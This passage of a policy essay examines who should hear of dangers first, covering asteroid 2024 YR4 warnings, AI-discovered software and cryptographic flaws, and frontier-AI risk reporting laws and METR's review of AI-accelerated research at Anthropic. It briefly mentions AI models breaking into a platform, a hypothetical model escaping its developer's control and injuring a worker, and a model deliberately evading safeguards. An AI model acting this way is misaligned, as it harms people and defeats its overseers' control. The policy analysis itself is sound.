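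Open data also brought in help that nobody could have planned. An amateur in Japan with a small telescope was among the first to confirm the discovery, and at least 63 observatories and other assets published more than 500 observations. One astronomer thought an amateur might unknowingly have photographed the asteroid in 2016, and that one good picture from then could have settled its orbit. Astronomers who want to warn only those who can help cannot know in advance who has such a picture.

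But some people who could have helped did not notice the public data. The Goldstone radar in California might have ruled out an impact in the first few days. Its operators would probably have tried if someone had alerted them by December 28, though nobody knew then that the asteroid was important. An infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed the asteroid until January 2, but the astronomers using it heard too late. Publishing data on a public website is a poor substitute for telling the people who need it, and NASA has since begun testing automatic alerts.

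This openness would make Sommer's policy very hard to carry out. If 2024 YR4 had been a ten-kilometre comet on course to hit Earth, the public could have watched the odds climb for weeks before anyone was certain. To be able to keep such an impact secret, governments would have to withhold data on every new object, including the harmless ones, and would lose much of the outside help that makes the predictions accurate.

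### Why the odds rose before they fell

Many journalists asked why the odds kept changing. After a few observations, astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere within a wide region. Suppose, for simplicity, that the region is a line a million kilometres long that includes Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometres across. If the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, the chance of impact is 1.3%. Better observations might shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid has not changed course. After a few more observations, the line usually no longer includes Earth, and the chance drops almost to zero.

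The odds of impact rise in both a real impact and a false alarm, so the two look alike at first. Officials would lose time to prepare if they waited until they were sure, but they would nearly always be wrong if they warned everyone at the first rise.

### Notification thresholds

Astronomers set different thresholds for different audiences. IAWN sends a formal notice when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Guidelines recommend that the space agencies start planning missions at the same 1% threshold if the object is over 50 metres and might hit within 50 years. The threshold for planning on the ground, such as preparing an evacuation, is 10%. According to minutes from IAWN (2025), its steering committee agreed on February 4 to send another notice if the odds passed 10%, fell below 1%, or were still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around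 April.

In 2003 the threshold for a public warning was far lower. Morrison and colleagues report that an astronomers' working group had set it at a one-in-a-million chance of impact within a century. They saw that a higher threshold would prevent false alarms, but feared it might also discourage the extra observations needed to determine whether an asteroid would hit. Astronomers usually made announcements to prompt those observations. Observers can now follow the public lists of risky objects, so governments need no warning until the odds reach 1%.

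At a 1.3% chance of impact, about 76 in 77 notices will still be false alarms. However, the IAWN minutes suggest that an object of this size reaches 1% only about once in 50 years, whereas airlines in the 1980s received some 600 bomb threats a year. People are unlikely to stop listening to asteroid notices that are this rare. The notices may become more frequent, since Borzych expects two new observatories to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as existing ones do.

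The recipients of the formal notices did not launch a mission. The space agencies' group decided in early February that it was too soon to recommend one, and chose to wait for more observations. This was reasonable, because the odds would probably fall and waiting until spring would lose little time. But Kendal and colleagues point out that no country or organisation has a clear mandate to deflect an asteroid, and that the public saw "the activation of a plan to make a plan". If the odds had kept rising, IAWN would have warned the right bodies, but nobody would have known which of them was supposed to act.

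### Maps of the threatened zone

NASA was less open about where the asteroid might land. On January 29 Lindley Johnson, NASA's former planetary defence chief, asked some outside organisations to keep their messages in line with NASA's. He told them it was too early to put maps of the threatened zone online, because the estimates had large errors and the odds would probably soon fall. NASA also thought such maps were misleading because they left out the vast stretch of space where the asteroid would pass safely.

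NASA held back official maps because it feared that people would misunderstand them, not because anyone could use them to cause an impact. An amateur published a map that was fairly accurate at the time, and a newspaper redrew it to cover several countries that had not been in the zone. Some smaller papers then copied the mistake. This supports NASA's fear, but holding back official maps did not keep maps out of the news. An official map would have given editors something to check against.

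IAWN's formal notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), describes the zone in words, listing the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. It estimates that the blast could do damage up to 50 kilometres away. If the zone was 20,000 kilometres long and every part was equally at risk, a town in the middle had about a 1 in 15,000 chance of being within range. A map with that figure printed on it would have been much less frightening than one with only a red line through the town.

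European Space Agency guidance similarly advised people to point out that a 1% chance of impact is a 99% chance of a miss. This is accurate, and Borzych found that most news coverage was factual and not sensational. But people who hear only that an impact is improbable may conclude that the risk is small, even when the harm would be enormous. That is a drawback because telescopes and deflection missions need public money.

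The people in the zone had the most to lose if governments did not pay for a mission. They could do almost nothing alone about an impact eight years away, but they had time to press their governments to act. Some of those governments had little influence over the response, because not every country belongs to the two international groups. Kendal and colleagues propose that the regions most directly affected by a predicted impact should have a right to request and receive help. People are unlikely to demand that help unless they know they live in one of those regions.

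## Security weaknesses found by AI: governments and large firms hear first

Publishing a flaw in a program, unlike publishing an asteroid's orbit, can help cause the harm it warns of, because criminals can use the flaw to break into every computer that runs the program. People who find such flaws therefore usually tell the program's maker first, and tell everyone else once a repair is ready. This *staged warning* follows the capacity criterion at first and the exposure criterion later. In 2026 AI models began to find flaws much faster than people could repair them, and the companies that built the models had to decide who should hear first.

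### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the model to the public. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in tests the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system that runs firewalls, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask the model to look for serious flaws overnight and have a working attack the next morning.

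More than 99% of the flaws had still not been fixed on the day of the announcement. Anthropic promised to publish the details of each flaw once it was fixed. In the meantime it published cryptographic commitments, a kind of sealed record that can later prove what the company knew.

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The eleven launch partners were the cloud-computing companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the networking and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the chip designers Broadcom and Nvidia; Apple; JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support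 open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

Anthropic chose whom to warn mostly by their ability to act. A repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation can protect millions of people who never hear of the flaw. JPMorganChase is a less clear case because it has many engineers but, as a bank, is also a likely target for attackers. Most other banks were not on the list.

Governments heard early too. Anthropic briefed senior US officials, including some at CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, before releasing the model to its partners. On the day of the announcement, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of major Wall Street banks to explain the danger. British regulators began urgent talks with the country's cybersecurity agency and planned to brief large banks, insurers and exchanges within two weeks. No law required Anthropic to notify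 any of them.

Digital Watch points out that one private company, Anthropic, was finding the flaws, coordinating their disclosure and deciding who could use the tool. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work. Its rival OpenAI was not a launch partner, although it was reportedly about six months from having a comparable model. In late March, a staff mistake had left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's unpublished files open to anyone with the links. They included a draft post about the model, and Anthropic brought the announcement forward.

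### Hospitals, water utilities and small firms

None of the launch partners runs a hospital or a water supply, and Digital Watch's detailed account mentions no help aimed at hospitals, water utilities or small businesses. These organizations were supposed to benefit when their suppliers repaired the software. For a clinic with new computers that update themselves, this may be as good as a direct warning, since the clinic could not have repaired the code itself.

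Staged warning works less well for a hospital with a fifteen-year-old scanner whose maker has closed, or a water utility that cannot easily stop its pumps to install an update. These organisations need money and technicians more than early news of a flaw. They can even become less safe when a supplier publishes a repair, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Staged warning can therefore leave more of the danger with organisations that take six months to update, while those that update within a day are protected.

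The AI companies later acknowledged part of this problem. On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other technology and financial organisations published an open letter about attacks that use AI, which they expected to become more frequent and complicated within months. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes what the signatories asked each group to do.

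| Addressee | Request |
|---|---|
| Organisations, governments, technology and AI companies | Make cyber defence an immediate priority for leaders, and fix existing weaknesses in their own software |
| Cybersecurity companies | Help others defend against attacks that use AI |
| Governments | Coordinate communication with each other and with industry |
| Leading AI companies | Give the defenders of critical infrastructure access to AI, money and training |

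The last request is the most useful to a water utility, and several of the companies it was addressed to had signed the letter. But Insurance Journal mentions no sums or deadlines, and without them a utility cannot tell what help to expect or complain that it is late. The first request is also of limited use to a two-doctor practice where one of the doctors looks after the computers.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

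The flaws found through Project Glasswing were mostly mistakes in particular programs, which their makers could correct. Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption are more serious. Encryption scrambles bank logins, private messages and hospital records so that only someone with the key can read them. If the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, a program that uses it can be unsafe even if it contains no mistakes, and everyone who uses the method has to replace it.

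*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for proving that a message or website is authentic. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before the model found the weakness, which took it about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and some companies, and published everything on July 28. This was a mild case, and the staged warning was easy to complete, because nobody was using HAWK yet. Anthropic added that researchers should consider what to do if a model finds a weakness that immediately affects systems in use.

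Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on December 5 that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. The companies are keeping the exact dates secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before anyone else.

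### The warnings by date

The public warnings came within a week. Most urged a faster move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. These methods rely on different mathematics, so they also avoid the weaknesses the AI models found.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave the warning | Addressee | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recent months" | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | The US government | Some encryption in use has weaknesses |
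| December 2 | The National Security Agency (NSA) | Owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | Speed up the move to post-quantum methods immediately |
| December 2 | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | Not named, but probably the general public | AI companies have made discoveries that affect some encryption, but there is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| December 2 | Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Organisations in general | Adopt post-quantum methods as soon as possible |
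| December 3 | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Public and private organisations | Speed up the move, starting with critical systems |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic | The general public | The companies' models found the weaknesses, which are not an immediate threat |

The NSA both protects the American government's communications and breaks other countries' codes. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, alongside its notice, the NSA published technical guidance mainly for classified and military networks and their contractors. The NSA said the matter was urgent because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they have the means. It also warned that agencies that buy equipment without the new protection may have to replace the hardware later at great expense.

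NIST, which sets standards for civilian use, addressed a much wider group than the NSA did. It told organisations to speed up the switch "aggressively" and said that it and other cryptographers urgently needed to revisit their projections (NIST, 2026).

British officials had also heard about the discovery before the public did. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. When the report appeared on December 6, a day after the labs' statement, the two companies still intended to keep their methods secret.

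### What the companies and agencies withheld

By December 5 the public knew that some widely used encryption had always had weaknesses in its mathematics, and that the post-quantum standards did not share them. Neither the labs nor the agencies had named the affected methods or explained how an attack would work.

Specialists worked out a likely answer to part of this within hours. The NSA's guidance listed methods for operators to look for in their systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) compared that list with the agency's earlier recommendations and concluded that one popular group of methods, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin reads the guidance much the same way in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). Matishak and Martin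 note that the guidance does not state this conclusion, and that none of the listed methods is approved for national security systems anyway.

The clue came from the guidance for operators, not the public statement. Operators need to know which method to replace, and the systems concerned have too many operators and vendors for the NSA to tell them all in confidence. A public statement that some encryption is weak helps attackers much less than a list of what to remove.

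### The case for telling the repairers first

An invented example shows why most security researchers favour staged warning for ordinary software. Suppose a flaw exposes 10,000 organisations and the maker needs 30 days to repair it. If the finder tells only the maker, attackers can use the flaw only if they have already found it themselves. If the chance of that is 10%, then on average 1,000 organisations are open to attack. If the finder publishes everything, attackers will know about the flaw, but suppose 20% of the organisations have staff who can protect them at once, perhaps by disconnecting some machines. The other 8,000 are open to attack for a month.

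Under these assumptions, secrecy is better unless the chance that attackers already know exceeds 80%, the share of organisations that could not protect themselves. A notice without details does better than full publication but may still do harm. If it enables 10% of the organisations to protect themselves and raises the attackers' chance from 10% to 15%, it leaves 1,350 open to attack. The notice would reduce the danger only if the attackers' chance stayed below about 11%. The example leaves out the benefit that publicity may make a lazy maker work faster because customers are complaining.

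The case for secrecy is weaker for flaws in encryption, because replacing encryption takes years instead of 30 days. An order that President Trump signed in June gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027, but they have far more money and expertise than a county hospital. An estimate of a 10% chance that attackers know about a flaw might be reasonable for one month, but it would be optimistic for four years. If another weakness is as cheap to find as HAWK's, a government or a large criminal group with a good enough model could easily afford the search.

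The companies pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Goldwasser had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), Goldwasser also argues for careful disclosure and warns that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

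Goldwasser's argument about research also matters for warnings. If others will probably find the same weakness, secrecy gives defenders a temporary head start, which only people who know there is something to repair can use. That supports telling a few expert repairers at once and the many thousands of other operators soon afterwards. It gives less support to a long private stage in which most operators do not know they should hurry.

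### Conflicting messages and market swings

The NSA told operators about a "significant threat" on the same day that it joined two other agencies in ruling out an "immediate and widespread" one. Few readers of a press release would distinguish an immediate threat from a widespread one, but Valsorda suggests that both statements could be true. An attack might be barely practical and so expensive that few organisations could carry it out, which would make the threat immediate but not widespread.

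An unrelated discovery made the news more confusing. On November 30 Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the type of mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, after sharing it with outside cryptographers and the government. Bellovin thinks the attack has little immediate importance for anyone without a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe". But someone casually following the news could have heard on Monday that AI had found a problem with the new methods, and on Wednesday that everyone should switch to them. NIST said on Thursday that it remained confident in its standards.

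Experts also disagreed in public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, telling people to assume that the problem affected both elliptic curves and RSA, another common method. Valsorda and Bellovin noticed that the NSA still accepted RSA with long enough keys as a stopgap. Prince had attended a briefing and they had not, so readers could not easily tell whom to believe.

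According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By Saturday a US official was assuring people that "bank accounts are not being drained" and that they did not need to hoard food. The two labs released their statement the same day, in coordination with the government. Caputo and colleagues describe the coordinated statements as an attempt to avoid repeating the earlier confusion.

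The price swings do not show that the public should have heard less. Rumours that AI was about to crack encryption were already circulating, and investors had to guess which warnings applied to which systems. A clear statement might also have moved prices, but cryptocurrency holders would at least have been reacting to the danger itself. Some had a practical reason to act. Tsai quotes a report that 50 bitcoins were moved from each of four wallets, inactive since the network's first year, to safer types of address within hours of the government's warning.

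### Who knew earlier

Prince wrote that Cloudflare had been briefed but could not yet share all the details. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, so it had a good reason to hear early, to help defend them. It also depends on the same encryption for its own business and competes with companies that may not have been told. As with the Pan Am threat, an early warning is easier to justify for people who need it to protect others than for people who are only exposed to the danger themselves.

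A briefed company can serve both its customers' interests and its own, and outsiders can't easily tell which comes first. Early notice is properly used to prepare an upgrade for customers, but it would be improper for the company to sell its bitcoins before the announcement. The labs also knew exactly which methods to remove from their own systems, while a hospital's software supplier had to work from the NSA's list and other people's interpretations of it. The supplier would accept this disadvantage more easily if it knew that the labs had used their head start to prepare tools for everyone.

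Relying on one government creates a similar inequality between countries. The labs reported to the United States, and the NSA chose to brief Britain. Countries that it did not brief may have learned of the weaknesses on December 2 along with everyone else, although their banks and hospitals use the same encryption. The NSA is also an unusual choice to help with repairs, because it could exploit abroad the same weaknesses that it wants Americans to fix. If it did, other countries' hospitals would be safer without the encryption that the NSA was helping its own government to replace. Telling a second government directly would reduce the dependence on the NSA's goodwill, but it would also give the secret to another agency that breaks codes.

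The secrecy also left the public with little independent advice. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) writes that academic cryptographers had said little about the undisclosed research. The most useful source of technical information had been the NSA, which much of the field regards as a malicious actor. NIST had published one short statement late on December 3, with no technical details and no link from its home page. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk losing access if they speak.

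These experts are best placed to tell the public whether the official reassurance is sound. With asteroid 2024 YR4, amateurs and rival observatories could check the odds for themselves. Here, the public had to trust the two labs that made the discovery and governments working closely with them. Two competing companies had found weaknesses separately and a British official had confirmed the discovery, which gave some independent support. But outsiders could not test the claim that mattered most to ordinary people, that nobody could use the weaknesses against them yet.

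### What an ordinary user could do at each date

During the private stage, ordinary people could do nothing about the danger because they had not heard of it, though for most of them this probably made no difference. Bellovin observes that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, whereas it hardly matters if somebody can eventually read his own Amazon purchase history.

A few people, like the NSA, have secrets that stay sensitive for years. A journalist's message to a source or a patient's psychiatric record might still do harm in ten years, and an adversary who copied it in October may one day be able to read it. Someone who had known of the danger could have used a messaging service that already had post-quantum protection, or met in person. A later warning cannot protect messages already copied. The private stage therefore denied these people a choice, though nobody outside the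 labs and the government can say for how long.

The NSA's notice on December 2 was for operators of classified systems, so it gave most people nothing to do. Valsorda advised everyone except specialists to make sure they could update their devices. Owners of old bitcoin wallets could move their coins. Employees could ask whether anyone at work was dealing with the problem, and they had a better reason to ask after NIST's statement on December 3, which covered ordinary businesses.

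In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto), the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti explains that individuals do not have to do anything directly because they do not design the systems, but he encourages them to choose services that use the latest methods. His advice shows that the public has some influence. Thousands of customers asking a bank when it will replace its encryption could make the project more urgent, and voters could press their representatives to pay for the work at public hospitals.

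The labs' December 5 statement added reassurance and explained where the weaknesses had come from, but it gave ordinary users no new instructions. Its main practical value was probably to stop people from doing something rash, such as emptying a bank account.

### Whether a general notice would have been enough

The three-agency statement of December 2 was a general notice without details, so the episode partly tests whether such a notice can satisfy the people exposed. The agencies told them that a danger existed, which is the least that anyone who relied on the encryption could expect. The confusion came largely from the other messages around the statement. A clearer notice could have explained in a paragraph that most people only need to install updates, that long-lived secrets are the main worry, and that the November 30 paper was a separate matter.

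It is harder to say whether the notice should have come sooner. Rival labs and foreign governments would have learned from even a vague announcement that encryption people were using had a weakness to find. But Anthropic's July paper had already shown that AI models could find such weaknesses, so capable attackers had good reason to look. A vague notice in, say, October would therefore probably have added little risk of misuse and brought little benefit to most users. The strongest argument for an earlier notice is that hospitals and small software suppliers, which need a long time to replace their encryption, would have had a few more months to budget for it.

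A general notice also leaves out which services are affected, which is what people with something to hide most need to know. Banks, hospitals and messaging companies could tell customers whether they have moved to post-quantum methods without revealing anything about the weaknesses. Residents can similarly check whether a chemical accident could reach their address without learning which valve might fail. Customers could then choose a safer service or complain to one that hasn't switched. A hospital that admitted to using old encryption might attract attackers, but anyone who connects to a website can usually see which methods it uses, so the admission would reveal little, at least for websites.

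## Reports on catastrophic AI risk: what officials, evaluators, investors and the public receive

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when to tell the US government about the weaknesses in encryption. Lawmakers have begun to make that decision for some other dangers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that set out what developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, must send to officials and what they must publish. The European Union has a code of practice on the same subject. But these rules leave gaps. In late 2026, much of what outsiders learned about one possible danger, AI speeding up AI development, came from an outside evaluator and a share offering.

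### Who receives what

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 to address catastrophic risk, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will lead to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks. They must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says this report summarises the model's capabilities, its intended uses and the results of risk assessments.

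Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the office and, according to the bill's digest at CalMatters, send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Incident reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

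The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

| Rules | What officials receive | What the public receives | What companies may leave out of the published version | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework; transparency report on each new model | Trade secrets and details that bear on cybersecurity, public safety or national security | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
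| New York, RAISE Act | Incident reports | The same documents as in California | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use; redacted audit report | Safety framework; summary of the audit and redacted audit report | Much the same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| EU code of practice | Framework and model reports, normally unredacted; incident reports | Summaries, if publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken safeguards | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

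The Illinois summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California's rule is similar. The EU's shortest deadline is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries follow the capacity criterion, since they go to officials who might reduce the harm. The published documents reach the people exposed only as part of a general audience, and nobody has to point them out to a town that a particular model might endanger. These documents are more useful to people who can act together, such as a campaign group that notices a company breaking its own framework and asks the attorney general to act. The EU code's condition for publishing summaries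 applies the capacity criterion even to the public, so wanting to know about a risk is not enough to entitle someone to a summary.

In Illinois, developers must post a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and must also send the redacted report to officials, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the developer keeps the full version. The officials who could act on the audit therefore start with no more of it than the public has. They might be able to demand the rest, but they would have to suspect that it contained something important.

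### The legislators' reasons

In SB 53, California's legislators found that timely incident reports let the government monitor and respond to emerging dangers, while information for the public increases transparency and accountability. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) similarly describes SB 315 as a law about safety, transparency and accountability.

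The incident reports that California receives are exempt from its Public Records Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). Legislators reasoned that publishing them might endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report while the danger lasts, but the exemption has no end date. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary, which may show how often incidents happen but not whose models caused them.

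Reports to officials are also only as useful as the officials' powers. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to stop using a model. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties, but a fine for breaking the rules does little about a danger that a company has reported correctly and on time. The European Commission has more power, because under the AI Act it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists both mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop among the gaps in British law.

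### When life is in imminent danger

If a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California's SB 53 requires it to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours. Some summaries of the Act imply that this report goes to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The Act does not require the developer to tell the people in danger. Illinois has the same deadline and, according to Cooley, also requires developers to report to "an appropriate authority".

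Suppose a developer loses control of a model, and the model injures a worker in one factory and still has access to the machines in a second. Under SB 53, the developer must tell an authority within a day, but it does not have to call the second factory, where someone could cut the power in a minute. Most companies would surely call, and one that did not might be sued for negligence. But the Act itself requires roughly what Justice Mosk thought was enough for therapists in the Tarasoff case, which was to notify the police.

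The rule makes more sense when a company cannot tell who is in danger. If a model has helped someone make a pathogen, a health department can reach the people at risk much better than a software company. A rule modelled on California's immunity for therapists would cover both cases by having the company notify the authority and make a reasonable effort to reach anyone it can identify as being in danger.

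The definition of an incident limits the rule further. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists harm from a catastrophic risk. It also lists, but only if they cause death or injury, loss of control and theft of or tampering with a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model). In all three cases somebody has already been hurt, so a report can warn only of further harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a fourth kind, in which a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. This kind does not require an injury, so it is the most useful of the four for preventing a first disaster.

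### What Anthropic published in August

Faster AI research would not normally count as an incident under any of these rules. It worries people because each model might help build a better one sooner, leaving everyone else less time to prepare. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this, which the company reaches when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

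In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that Anthropic gave to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In that version, the company's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

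METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". At 1.97 times the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes about three days longer than it would at exactly twice. That difference matters for deciding whether the company has crossed its own threshold, but hardly matters to anyone trying to prepare. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two, and that the company itself thought the true figure might be higher.

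METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and questions that were not detailed enough.

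### What METR saw and what it could publish

From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and let it interview Anthropic researchers. METR did not use the unreleased models. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase by October.

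Progress that used to take two years would now take one year at METR's central estimate, about a year and a half at the low end of its range, and eight months at the high end. The difference matters to a legislature that needs a year to pass a law.

Outsiders have little evidence with which to check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The report could still state its main conclusions, and METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

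The public benchmark figures do not settle the matter. Brinsa reports that METR's main analysis of them gave a speed-up of 1.9, but that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, though METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

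METR is an unusual recipient because it is no more exposed to AI than anyone else and cannot make Anthropic slow down. It is useful because it can check what the company says, which gives people who could act a reason to believe the company. It was like a doctor who may tell a patient how risky a drug is but must keep most of the test results secret, though the patient can at least refuse the drug or ask another doctor.

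Most people heard even less. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year ago. This is a fair headline, but it omits that the finding applies only to well-specified tasks.

### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster AI development is the danger, then publishing details that help rivals go faster adds to it, even if the rivals mean no harm. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the hidden material Anthropic would have withheld for safety alone. Because Anthropic imposes the risk, it should expect outsiders to be more suspicious of this reason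 than if METR had given it.

The reason is a weaker argument against showing the evidence to officials in confidence. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White called the information "highly commercially sensitive", said that it could accelerate other developers, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

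Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that reasons for not publishing something don't justify withholding it from a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI developers. Under the capacity criterion, Byrne's committee has at least as good a claim to the evidence as METR had, because Parliament can change the law and METR cannot. Anthropic might answer that committees leak and that each extra reader adds some risk, but it had already taken that risk with METR.

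Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic would then no longer control who sees the evidence, but Congress would have to decide what to keep secret.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had prospective investors to inform. In an amended prospectus, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company filed a second amendment saying it had now met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

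In a technical report dated the day before, Anthropic said that it did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the technical report assesses only Mythos 5.2, while the filing also takes into account models that Anthropic has yet to build. Still, someone who read only the technical report could easily have been reassured.

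US securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so the warnings it requires are addressed to people exposed to financial loss. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) directs readers to the risks they should consider "before buying shares". Someone who buys one share at the middle of the expected price range can lose $74, and the filing is written to help that person decide whether to buy. People who buy no shares face the same danger from advanced AI but get no such document, although anyone may read the filing.

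For the buyer, this is an informed-choice warning, and an unusually good one, because it is easy not to buy a share. Buyers as a group also have some capacity to act, because Anthropic hoped to raise about $59 billion from its part of the sale and investors who disliked what they read could refuse to buy. They lose much of this influence once they have bought, because a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

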